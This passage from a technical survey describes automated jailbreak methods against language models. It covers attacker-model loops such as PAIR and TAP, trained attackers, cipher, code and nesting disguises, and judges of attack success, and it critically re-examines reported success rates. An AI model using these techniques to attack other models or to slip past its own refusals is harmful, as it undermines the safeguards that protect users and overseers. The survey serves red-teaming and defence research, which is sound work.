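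That paper also found that a fivefold headline improvement disappeared when the candidate programs were rerun and checked. Selection can make such errors worse, because a program that exploits a scoring flaw survives and has descendants that exploit the same flaw. This can also happen in a jailbreak search with a lenient judge.

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, tested altered prompts on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Automated classifiers flagged 312 cases in which the model seemed to answer an altered version of a request it had refused, but human checkers confirmed only 19. The researchers didn't use the models' responses to guide their mutations, but an evolutionary search that relied on the same classifiers would have treated all 312 cases as successes and bred from them.

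A fair test would give both methods the same starting prompts, rewriting model and token budget. One method would always rewrite the original prompts, while the other would rewrite the fittest descendants. People would then check the successes from both, ideally on questions that neither search had used. *RedDarwin* (2026) does part of this by freezing its evolved attacks before testing them on separate questions and new models.

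## Language models as attackers

Most of the searches described so far use a language model only for mutation, while a separate program decides what to keep. A language model can also run more of the search itself, as an attacker model. Researchers either prompt a general-purpose model to revise its own attempts or train a model for the task.

| Use | What the model receives | What carries over between attempts |
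| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutation tool (GPTFuzzer) | A template and an instruction for changing it | The pool of templates |
| Prompted attacker (PAIR) | The question, its earlier prompts and the target's responses | The record of the exchange |
| Trained attacker (MasterKey) | An existing prompt to rewrite | Usually nothing, because the learning took place beforehand |

### PAIR and TAP

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. They worked at the University of Pennsylvania. PAIR repeats four steps:

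1. The attacker model receives the question and writes a prompt.
2. The target model responds.
3. A judge decides whether the response is a jailbreak.
4. If it isn't, the prompt, response and verdict go back to the attacker, which assesses what to improve and writes another prompt.

If the bookshop chatbot replies that it can't discuss endings, PAIR's attacker model receives that refusal and can use its wording to revise the next prompt. Each prompt starts a new conversation with the target, so earlier failures don't affect the target's response.

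PAIR runs 30 of these exchanges per question, with up to three prompts in each, for a maximum of 90 queries. With the open model Mixtral as the attacker, it succeeded on 88 of 100 questions on Vicuna-13B, 73 on Gemini-Pro and about 50 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It managed only 4 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 3 on an early Claude model and none on Claude 2.1. Successful attacks took an average of 10 queries on Vicuna, 24 on GPT-4 and 33 on GPT-3.5. These averages exclude queries on questions where PAIR failed.

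Revising prompts seems to matter less in PAIR than the design suggests. When Chao and colleagues allowed longer exchanges, successes were most likely at the first or second prompt, and results got worse beyond 50 prompts because the attacker started repeating itself. They therefore chose many short exchanges, which makes PAIR fairly close to plain resampling with a good set of instructions. Removing the step in which the attacker assesses its progress lowered success on Vicuna from 93% to 87%, but chance could explain much of that drop, since the default version scored 88% on the same model in the main test.

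*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), from Yale University, Google Research and the security company Robust Intelligence, extended PAIR into TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning. In each round, TAP's attacker writes four revisions of every surviving prompt. A second model, the evaluator, removes revisions that no longer match the original request, so TAP doesn't waste queries on them. TAP sends the rest to the target, and the evaluator scores the responses from 1 to 10. If none is a jailbreak, TAP starts another round with the ten highest-scoring prompts, up to a limit of ten rounds. With one revision per prompt and no pruning, TAP is the same as PAIR.

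They compared the two on 50 questions, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge:

| Target model | TAP: success | TAP: mean queries | PAIR: success | PAIR: mean queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

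PAIR averaged exactly 60 queries on Llama 2, where it never succeeded, so 60 was probably its limit. TAP's settings allow up to 340 queries, with 4 in the first round, 16 in the second and 40 in each of the other eight. TAP usually used far fewer, but its higher limit may explain some of its lead on Claude 3 Opus.

An ablation on GPT-4 Turbo tested TAP's two additions separately. Removing branching reduced the success rate from 84% to 48%. Removing the check for off-topic prompts reduced it from 84% to 72% and raised the average number of queries from 22.5 to 55.4. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that off-topic prompts can fill all ten places and push out the relevant ones.

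### AutoDAN-Turbo's library

PAIR and TAP keep no record of what worked from one question to the next. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker a growing library of what has worked. Despite its name, it doesn't use AutoDAN's genetic algorithm. It came from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, five other American universities and NVIDIA.

A scoring model rates each response. When one attempt scores higher than another, a summarising model describes what changed between the two prompts. The program stores this description as a strategy, indexed by the target's response to the weaker attempt. If a target later gives a similar response, the program can retrieve the strategy. The attacker's weights never change, so a different model can use the same library of strategies.

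On the 400 questions of HarmBench, a public test set, AutoDAN-Turbo had an average success rate of 57.7% across eight models from 2023 and 2024, compared with 33.1% for the best of five other black-box attacks. The 74.3% higher success rate claimed in the abstract is the relative increase, equal to about 25 percentage points. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate was 88.5% on GPT-4 Turbo but at most 3% on Claude 2 and Claude 2.1.

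The program had already gone through the same 400 questions five times to build its library, which could have inflated the results. The effect was probably small, because success fell by less than 4% when Liu and colleagues switched to questions from other datasets.

### MasterKey's training

MasterKey, the Singapore-led project from 2023, trained the attacking model's weights. Deng and colleagues first measured how well existing prompts worked. They tried 85 prompts with 20 questions on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, running each combination ten times, for a total of 68,000 queries. They counted any attempt to answer as a success, even if the answer was inaccurate, and reported an average success rate of 7.33%.

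The success counts add up to 1,991, which is 2.9% of 68,000, but the published percentages would be right for 27,200 queries. Either the counts or the description of the experiment must be wrong.

The training had three stages:

1. **Building the dataset.** Deng and colleagues replaced product names in the 85 prompts with general words, so that the prompts would suit any chatbot. They then had ChatGPT write variants.
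2. **Continued pre-training and task tuning.** They trained Vicuna-13B to continue the text of jailbreak prompts, which made it familiar with how such prompts read. They then trained it on pairs of original and reworded prompts, so that it learned to do the rewording.
3. **Reward-ranked fine-tuning.** They tested reworded prompts on several chatbots and gave each prompt one point per success. A prompt that worked in 12 combinations of question and chatbot scored 12. Further training on both good and bad examples taught the model which kinds of rewording to prefer.

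For the main test, MasterKey and three untrained models each wrote ten versions of the 85 prompts. These are the success rates per query, averaged over four categories of question:

| Writer of the prompts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Bing Chat | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (the 85 originals) | 21.1% | 7.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.7% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
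| GPT-3.5 | 23.6% | 8.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 | 32.7% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| MasterKey | 43.7% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 13.6% | 21.6% |

The increase from 1.4% to 21.6% overstates the effect of training. Untrained Vicuna often returned a fragment of the original instead of rewording it, so much of the gain came from teaching it to follow the instruction. MasterKey's average was nearly twice GPT-4's, which is a more informative comparison. Its lead was largest on Bard and Bing Chat, where it may also have benefited from what Deng and colleagues had inferred about those services' defences.

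They also report that 26.05% of MasterKey's prompts worked at least once, which is the average of the paper's figures for GPT-3.5 (38.2%), GPT-4 (42.3%), Bard (11.2%) and Bing Chat (12.5%). Three of these four figures contradict the table above if every prompt got the same number of queries. For example, if only 11.2% of the prompts ever worked on Bard, at most 11.2% of the queries could have succeeded, but the table lists 14.5%.

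In an ablation, both the fine-tuning and the reward stage improved the results. In a small test on Baidu's Ernie, 20 prompts translated into Chinese succeeded 6.45% of the time. Deng and colleagues took this as evidence that the prompts work across languages, but they didn't test the original prompts on Ernie for comparison.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

More recent attackers learn from their own attempts during training. In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write a jailbreak from the question alone. Eight of the nine authors worked in China, most of them at the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen.

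For each question, the attacker writes a group of prompts. Training then favours those that did better than the group's average. If prompt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Suppose that one prompt in four works and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The successful prompt gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the attacker learns nothing. Zhang and colleagues had warned of this problem when they presented JADE.

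Guo and colleagues first trained an attacker model on 2,000 worked examples, then rewarded it for prompts that kept to the question and differed from one another. Without a reward for variety, this kind of training tends to produce the same successful attack again and again. The researchers then made three copies of the target with weakened safety training, and the attacker practised on them in order, from the weakest to the strongest.

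On HarmBench, Jailbreak-R1 averaged 65% across eight models, compared with 52% for AutoDAN-Turbo, 46% for TAP and 42% for PAIR. It reached 62% on GPT-4o, 47% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 36% on Claude 3.5. A version trained without the worked examples averaged 56%. Much of Jailbreak-R1's lead over PAIR and TAP therefore didn't depend on imitating existing jailbreaks.

Several later projects change what the attacker learns from:

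- *There are Levels to It* (2025) trains an attacker for whole conversations and estimates how useful each message will be later on.
- Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, base part of the reward on attention, which measures how much weight the target gives each word. They worked at Xidian University and Xi'an Jiaotong University. Chat services don't reveal attention, so this kind of training needs a model whose internals the researchers can read.
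- *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) covers goals beyond the usual prohibited questions, such as leaking data, and reports improvement even on goals that were absent from training.

*Red-TTT* (2026), from Johns Hopkins University, trains the attacking model during the attack, updating its weights after each round of attempts on a question. Earlier trained attackers have fixed weights once an attack begins. Red-TTT also trains for the best attempt in a group instead of the average, since an attack succeeds if even one prompt works.

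### Reasoning models as attackers

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they respond, may need less special training to act as attackers. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four of them a single set of instructions and let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models. The researchers, based at the University of Stuttgart and the Spanish research institute ELLIS Alicante, used 70 prohibited requests and counted a success only if the target gave detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

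Their headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. It counts a request as answered if any of the 36 combinations of attacker and target succeeded, which inflates the figure much as repeated rewriting did for JADE. The results for individual models are more useful, although they are also pooled, over nine targets for each attacker and four attackers for each target:

| Attacker | Requests answered by any target | Target | Requests answered for any attacker |
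| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | GPT-4o | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | o4-mini | 34% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

When Hagendorff and colleagues put the 70 requests to the targets directly, even the most compliant target gave a fully harmful response to only 3, so the conversations clearly made a difference. But every attacker in the study had reasoning training, so the results can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of having ten turns to persuade the target.

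### Training against prompting

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues at Cisco, the Swiss university EPFL and research institutes in Tübingen tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Success also rose with the attacker's scores on social-science questions, which fits the idea that these attacks rely on persuasion.

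This trend puts small trained attackers at a disadvantage. MasterKey has 13 billion parameters and Jailbreak-R1 has 7 billion, while the models they attack get more capable every few months. Testers who rely on prompting can switch to a stronger attacker as soon as one is available, but those who use a trained attacker have to train a new base model, although they could reuse much of the training data.

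Training can still give an attacker abilities that prompting doesn't. Guo and colleagues found that asking their small model to plan before writing didn't improve its attacks until they had fine-tuned it on examples of such planning. Reasoning models can already plan, so general models may now have part of what a specialist attacker learned in 2025, but they aren't normally trained against real refusals or rewarded for variety. *Red-TTT* assumes that adapting to a particular target will remain worthwhile. A direct test would compare a small trained attacker with a strong prompted one on the same targets, with the same judge and query budget, but none of these studies did so.

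### When the attacker refuses

An attacker model may have had safety training too. Chao and colleagues tried three attackers against Vicuna, and GPT-3.5 had the lowest success rate at 69%, compared with 88% for the much smaller Mixtral and 78% for Vicuna itself. They suggested that GPT-3.5's safety training got in the way and that open models made it easier to enforce the required output format, but their experiment can't separate these two effects.

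Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue, citing ethical limits, but usually only after the target had given a harmful response. Qwen3 235B sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. It also revealed its plans to the target, so its 13% doesn't reflect refusals alone. Grok 3 Mini carried on and asked for more detail.

Refusals therefore make some models poor attackers but do little to limit the method, because the person running the attack can choose another model or train the refusals out of one with open weights. Using a model only as a mutation tool also seems to avoid most of the problem. PAPILLON did about as well against GPT-4 when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote its templates as when Vicuna did, even though GPT-3.5 had been the weakest attacker in PAIR.

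## Cipher, encoding and code framings

PAIR and its successors search for more persuasive ways to word a question. Other attacks keep the question but change its form, for example by enciphering it or embedding it in a programming task. Models have often learned to read these forms without learning to refuse requests written in them.

Suppose the bookshop trained its chatbot on thousands of examples in which a customer asks in plain English who the murderer is and the chatbot declines. The chatbot had already learned to read computer code, tables and several old ciphers from its original training text. If someone enciphers the question, the chatbot may still be able to decode it, but the enciphered question doesn't resemble any of the refusal examples.

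### Two explanations

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, called this gap between a model's abilities and its refusals "mismatched generalisation", the explanation given earlier for JADE's results.

Their other explanation, competing objectives, is a conflict between things the model has learned to do. Training rewards a chatbot for following instructions and continuing text plausibly, as well as for refusing prohibited questions. An attacker can add harmless-looking instructions that are hard to follow while refusing. The model may then recognise that the question is prohibited and still answer it.

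Many jailbreak prompts combine both mechanisms, so one success isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Wei and colleagues tested the two separately on 32 prohibited requests and labelled the responses by hand. To test competing objectives, they left the request in plain English and changed only the instructions around it. GPT-4 answered 8 of the 32 requests with one set of instructions and none when the researchers reversed them. With a second pair of prompts, it answered 7 and 2 requests, a difference that could be due to chance.

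To test mismatched generalisation, the researchers put the requests into a common text encoding. GPT-4 answered 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, and 91% of its responses were unclear, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding. A popular role-play prompt worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo (97% of requests) than on GPT-4 (75%). This contrast is the best evidence in the paper for two separate mechanisms. If every jailbreak worked by setting instructions against refusals, encoding shouldn't have failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was easier to jailbreak with role-play.

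Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the models or their training data, so they called their confirmation indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) later refined the two explanations by comparing the kinds of language each training stage covers.

An encoded request usually comes with surrounding text that tells the model what to do with it, and that text may cause the jailbreak. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) separates the two effects by testing each request in three forms: plain, plain with the surrounding text, and encoded with the surrounding text. Encoding can't explain a drop in refusals between the first and second forms, because neither is encoded.

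The same study adds harmless requests on matching topics. In an invented example, a model that refuses 90% of harmful encoded requests and 88% of harmless ones barely distinguishes between them, even though the first figure alone makes it look safe.

### Ciphers

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) presented CipherChat, which enciphers the question, adds an explanation of the cipher and worked examples, and uses an ordinary program to decipher the response. The researchers worked at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, its separate university in Shenzhen, and Tencent AI Lab. In the main test, which covered 11 categories of harm, the most effective English cipher produced unsafe responses 23.7% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% on GPT-4.

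Yuan and colleagues also tested a plain-language version that kept the framing text and examples but used no cipher. On English questions about crime, it got unsafe responses from GPT-4 70.9% of the time, about as often as the best real cipher. The researchers suggested that the model had a "secret cipher". A simpler explanation is that the framing and examples were enough to elicit unsafe responses, which would fit the competing-objectives account better.

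But the real ciphers did contribute something. Without the framing text, the plain-language version fell to 1%, while three real ciphers still reached 53% to 61%. When the researchers replaced the unsafe examples with harmless ones, two of those ciphers still reached 26% and 40%, and the third fell to 2%. Letter-by-letter ciphers that the researchers invented didn't work even with more than ten examples. This fits mismatched generalisation, since the model could not have learned those ciphers in pre-training.

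### Code

*CodeChameleon* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the model custom code functions for decoding the question, so the tester doesn't have to rely on ciphers the model already knows. The researchers, all from Fudan University, tested it on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and five models from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families. It succeeded on 77.5% of 820 questions on average, and on 86.6% with GPT-4.

In their ablation on Llama 2, disguising the question raised the success rate by 24 percentage points when the instructions were ordinary text and by 63 points when they were code. Removing the decoding function lowered the success rate by 30 to 47 points, depending on the model. The models recovered the exact question at most 14% of the time, but GPT-4 judged that they had recovered its aim at least 86% of the time.

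Lv and colleagues think that a safety-trained model first checks the user's intent and then writes its response. To test this, they began the response with an agreeable opening and let Llama 2 models continue it. The models gave harmful responses to 88–99% of requests, even though the requests weren't disguised. The result shows how much refusal depends on the first few words of the response, which GCG also exploits. It is weaker evidence that the models check intent separately.

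*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) also sets the question as a code-completion task. The researchers came from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and East China Normal University. They tested three versions on eight models from the GPT, Claude and Llama 2 families. The average success rate rose from 51% for the version closest to ordinary prose to 68% for the next and 78% for the least prose-like, as mismatched generalisation predicts.

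The success rate of above 80% on all the models claimed in the abstract uses the best version for each model. No single version exceeded 80% on every model, and the one with the highest average reached only 54% on Llama-2-7B.

The ablations on 50 questions show that the code has to be part of the task. Adding unrelated code to a plain question left success at 0% on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Expressing the decoding step as code instead of comments raised success on Claude 2 from 2% to 24% in the version closest to prose. Rewriting the whole task in a rarer programming language raised it again, to 74%. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of that language in the models' training data, but success also reached 72% with a widely used language, so rarity can't explain most of the increase.

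Extra training on code may widen the gap between a model's abilities and its refusals. Code Llama, which is Llama-2-70B with more code training, answered 93% of the questions in the form closest to prose, while the original answered 40%. The extra training could also have weakened the model's refusals in general.

### Rewording, nesting and text structures

ReNeLLM has a language model reword the question and then nests the result inside an ordinary-looking task. It comes from Nanjing University and the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, tested it on 520 questions with seven models from the GPT, Claude and Llama 2 families. These are the success rates for four of them:

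| Version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Llama-2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original question | 1.9% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| One rewording (better of two) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| One nesting task | 95.4% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Nesting task and one rewording (better of two) | 92.7% | 37.5% | 26.9% | 22.7% |
| Complete method | 86.9% | 58.9% | 69.6% | 51.2% |

Rewording alone had almost no effect. Nesting was enough for GPT-3.5, but the other models usually answered only when ReNeLLM combined the two. The last row also includes a search over many combinations, so rewording and nesting don't account for the whole increase.

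Ding and colleagues also found good evidence for competing objectives. When they used GPT-4 as a classifier, it identified 89% of ReNeLLM's prompts as harmful, although it had answered most of the questions in the main test. Adding an instruction to put safety first lowered ReNeLLM's success on GPT-4 from 48% to 5%. GPT-4 could evidently recognise the requests as harmful but didn't give refusal enough priority. GPT-3.5 identified only 18% of the prompts, and the same instruction lowered ReNeLLM's success on it only from 95% to 82%, so its failures look more like failures to recognise harm. These figures cover only harmful prompts, so the instruction may also have made the models refuse harmless ones.

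*StructuralSleight* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2024), from Xidian University and the University of Southampton, embeds the question in an uncommon text structure, such as a diagram or table written in characters. The researchers tested 12 structures on six models. Structure alone worked 67% of the time on GPT-3.5 but averaged 6% on the other five: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 2, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B.

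They then added a second disguise. For each of those five models, the best of 24 combinations reached between 60% and 96%, including the 94.6% on GPT-4o that the abstract highlights. On Claude 2, the 24 results ranged from 0% to 96%, so a model that resists one disguise may be very vulnerable to another. A third disguise lowered the best result on every model and halved it on Llama 3, from 92% to 46%. Li and colleagues think the prompts had become too complicated for the models to follow.

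### Fixed transformations and searches

CipherChat and CodeAttack apply a fixed transformation to each question. Once the tester has chosen a version, each question takes one call to the target model, with no feedback or search. The attacks are automated only in the sense that a program can prepare the prompts.

ReNeLLM adds a search that picks rewordings at random, checks that the result is still harmful, nests it in a randomly chosen task and tries again if the judge doesn't record a success. StructuralSleight tries every structure, keeps the best from each of four groups and then tests those with each disguise. With 520 questions, the two stages take 6,240 and 12,480 calls per model. Finding the best combination therefore takes 18,720 calls, after which it needs only one call per question.

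A fuzzer can treat each of these transformations as a mutation operator, applying it to part of the seed pool and using it more often if it works. A fixed transformation takes less compute than GPTFuzzer's operators because it doesn't call a rewriting model. If the response is encoded, the program has to decode it before the judge can assess it. *MetaCipher* (2025) describes a similar system that has 21 ciphers and uses a record for each target model to choose the next cipher.

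Most of the five attacks come from natural-language-processing groups. Security groups have mostly pursued the broader idea of finding forms of input that safety training covers poorly. JADE does this with grammar and TemplateFuzz with chat formats. EvoJail, from specialists in evolutionary computation, evolves the disguises themselves. The toolkit EasyJailbreak includes several of the attacks from the language-processing groups.

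### When the model can't decode the question

An encoded jailbreak works only if the model decodes the question and then answers it. If $d$ is the share of questions it decodes and $c$ is the share of those that it answers, then

$$\text{ASR} = d \times c$$

ASR can rise and then fall as models become more capable, as a hypothetical example with three models shows. The weakest decodes 10% of the questions and answers 90% of those, for an ASR of 9%. A stronger one decodes 90% and answers 80% of those, for an ASR of 72%. The strongest decodes all of them but answers only 20% and refuses the rest, so its ASR is 20%.

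CipherChat's results allow a rough estimate of the two parts. Yuan and colleagues had people check whether 50 responses per cipher were natural and relevant, and measured unsafe responses on the full set of questions about crime. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 can be compared on three encodings:

| Encoding | Model | Valid responses | Unsafe responses | Unsafe as a share of valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
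| English | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% | 37.2% | 78% |
| English | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.3% | 68% |
| Chinese, first | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 39.2% | 75% |
| Chinese, first | GPT-4 | 98% | 46.2% | 47% |
| Chinese, second | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 26.6% | 37% |
| Chinese, second | GPT-4 | 98% | 10.7% | 11% |

GPT-4 was more unsafe overall in two of the three comparisons, which is the basis for the paper's title. But in all three, a smaller share of its valid responses were unsafe. Its higher overall rates came from understanding more of the questions. Claude 2 gave valid responses to the English encoding 96% of the time, and none were unsafe, so a model that can decode a question won't necessarily answer it.

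Decoding ciphers was still difficult for the leading models of early 2025. *CipherBank* (2025) tested this without a jailbreak on models including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and the best score was 45.14. An attacker could nevertheless succeed by trying several ciphers. In *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025), at least one cipher worked on o4-mini for 81% of 1,583 requests, but three or more worked for only 30%.

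*MetaCipher* tests 21 ciphers on 12 models. On every model without reasoning training, more than 93% of the requests succeeded with at least one cipher. Reasoning models other than DeepSeek's resisted much better, but 45% of the requests still succeeded on the most resistant, Gemini 2.5 Pro. As with JADE, counting a success on any attempt inflates these figures. Models tended to recognise and refuse the simplest ciphers and to decode the most complicated ones wrongly, so ciphers of intermediate complexity were the most dangerous.

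Small open models can still fail at the first step, decoding the text. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) leaves out one well-known cipher because none of the tested models could decode it. Llama-3.1-8B also couldn't decode a second common encoding. Two larger Qwen2.5 models could, but only about a fifth of their responses passed a low threshold for harm.

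More capable models meet the decoding condition more often. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measures how well Anthropic's Claude models answer difficult science questions inside a jailbreak prompt. Decoding success correlated strongly with performance ($r=0.793$), and Claude Opus 4.5 decoded ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 couldn't. These results concern $d$ and don't show how often the models would refuse a prohibited question after decoding it.

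### What safety training has changed

Training on disguised requests helps protect a model, at least against the disguises included in the training. After Ding and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on harmful requests nested in one kind of task, the success rate of attacks using a similar task fell from 100% to 0%, but attacks using a less similar task still succeeded 88.1% of the time. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. The model refused every role-play prompt in their tests, even those containing harmless requests, but at least one other attack succeeded for each of the 32 prohibited requests.

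More recent models have closed some of these gaps. *StructBreak* (2026) reports that requests written inside images now succeed less often on models such as GPT-5, and attributes this to better text recognition and targeted defences. Its attack uses complicated visual structures instead. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) combines techniques that a model resists individually, on the theory that safety training did not cover the combination.

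Reasoning models did better in MetaCipher's tests, which suggests that having a model write out the decoded question before responding may be another way to close the gap. The question is then in plain language, where ordinary refusal training should apply. The models also differed in their safety training, so this is only a possible explanation.

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that larger models alone wouldn't solve the problem, because each new ability needs matching refusals. They called this goal "safety-capability parity". It also applies to separate safeguards, because a filter can miss a request that only the more capable model behind it can interpret.

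## Deciding whether a jailbreak succeeded

A fuzzer can send thousands of prompts in a night, and something has to decide which of the responses count as successes.

### The oracle problem

Software testers call the general version of this difficulty the oracle problem. A machine can produce inputs much faster than anyone can work out the correct output for each one. Crashes are easy to recognize as bugs, because a program should never crash, whatever the input. For subtler bugs, testers can check relations that must hold between outputs, which is called metamorphic testing. For example, the sines of 40 and 140 degrees are equal, so if a program gives different values for them, a tester can tell that something is wrong without knowing the correct value.

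Similarly, a chatbot that refuses a request should also refuse it when it is reworded. A computer can compare two sines exactly, but with a chatbot, someone has to decide whether the reworded request still asks for the same thing, whether the response refuses it, and, if not, whether the response contains what the request asked for.

Yu and colleagues note that some researchers avoid free-text answers by asking yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. These answers are easy to judge, but a model's choice between A and B is weak evidence of whether it would write out a page of instructions.

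### Borderline responses

The four classes that Yu and colleagues used (full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance) come down to one test: does the response contain the prohibited content? That settles many cases, but not all of them. Suppose a customer asks the bookshop chatbot who the murderer is, and the correct answer is the gardener:

| Response | Why it is hard to classify |
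| --- | --- |
| "I can't discuss endings, but I'd keep an eye on the gardener." | It opens as a refusal and then gives the answer as a hint |
| "The murderer is someone the family trusted." | It sounds like compliance but reveals very little |
| "It was the cook." | It complies, but the answer is wrong, so it spoils nothing |
| A confession scene from a different novel | It spoils an ending, but not the one the customer asked about |

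Researchers treat such cases differently. The MasterKey team counted any attempt to answer, even an inaccurate one, while Hagendorff and colleagues required detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. "It was the cook" would succeed under the first rule but probably fail under the second.

Yu and colleagues found that most of the responses their judge misclassified were also hard for people to classify. They refer readers to examples in "Appendix XXX", which appears to be a placeholder left in by mistake.

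### Five judges on the same responses

To build and test a judge, Yu and colleagues manually labelled ChatGPT's responses to all 7,700 combinations of human-written template and question. They used the responses to 80 of the questions to train RoBERTa, a small language model that can learn to classify text, and kept the 1,540 responses to the other 20 for testing.

They compared it with four other judges. The simplest searched for common refusal phrases and counted any response without one as a jailbreak. Another, OpenAI's moderation service, checked for content that broke the company's usage policies. The other two were ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were given instructions based on the four classes.

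| Judge | Accuracy | Real jailbreaks it accepted | Failures it accepted by mistake | Time for 1,540 responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal phrases | 71.0% | 34.3% | 8.8% | Under 1 second |
| Moderation service | 67.6% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 4 minutes |
| ChatGPT | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 9 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 92.5% | 8.2% | 87 minutes |
| Trained RoBERTa | 96.2% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 37 seconds |

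The third column is the true positive rate and the fourth is the false positive rate. These rates and the accuracy figures imply that about 545 of the 1,540 responses, or 35%, were real jailbreaks. A judge that labeled every response a failed jailbreak would therefore have been 65% accurate, and the first two judges were barely more accurate than that.

The phrase list missed about two-thirds of the jailbreaks, probably in part because partially compliant responses include warnings, which share much of their wording with refusals. The moderation service missed seven out of eight. Yu and colleagues point out that a response can answer a prohibited question without using any alarming words. A judge may therefore need to see the question to recognize that the response is harmful.

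GPT-4 was fairly accurate but slow. At the speed in the table, it would take about 47 hours to judge a run of 50,000 queries, compared with 20 minutes for RoBERTa.

RoBERTa also had an advantage over GPT-4 in this test because it was trained on 6,160 responses labelled by the same people who labelled the test set. Its training could therefore reflect how they settled borderline cases, whereas GPT-4 was given only their written instructions.

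The test was also easier than judging responses in a fuzzing run, where the templates are new and the responses often come from a different model. The training and test sets shared no questions, but both used the same 77 templates, and every response came from ChatGPT. The judge's 96.2% accuracy on this test therefore doesn't show how accurate it is in a fuzzing run.

### When successes are rare

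Even if the error rates carried over exactly, the share of accepted responses that were real successes would depend on how often the attack works. If $p$ is the share of responses that are real successes, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{share of accepted responses that are real} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Here are the results for 10,000 responses and the RoBERTa judge's rates:

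| | 20% are real successes | 1% are real successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real successes | 2,000 | 100 |
| Real successes the judge accepts | 1,882 | 94 |
| Failures | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| Failures the judge accepts | 217 | 268 |
| Share of accepted responses that are real | 90% | 26% |

The judge is equally good in both columns, but in the second, so many attempts fail that a 2.7% error rate produces almost three times as many false successes as real ones. An error rate that hardly matters on an easy target can therefore ruin the results on a well-defended one, which is usually the target people care about.

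Error rates also change with the target. The handwritten templates had about 96 recorded successes in 7,700 attempts on Llama-2-7B-Chat. If Yu and colleagues used the same judge there, as their set-up suggests, a 2.7% false positive rate would have produced about 200 false successes. The judge's false positive rate must therefore have been lower on Llama 2 than on ChatGPT, perhaps because Llama 2 refused more plainly. But we can't tell from the total how many of the 96 successes were real.

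### How a search collects the judge's mistakes

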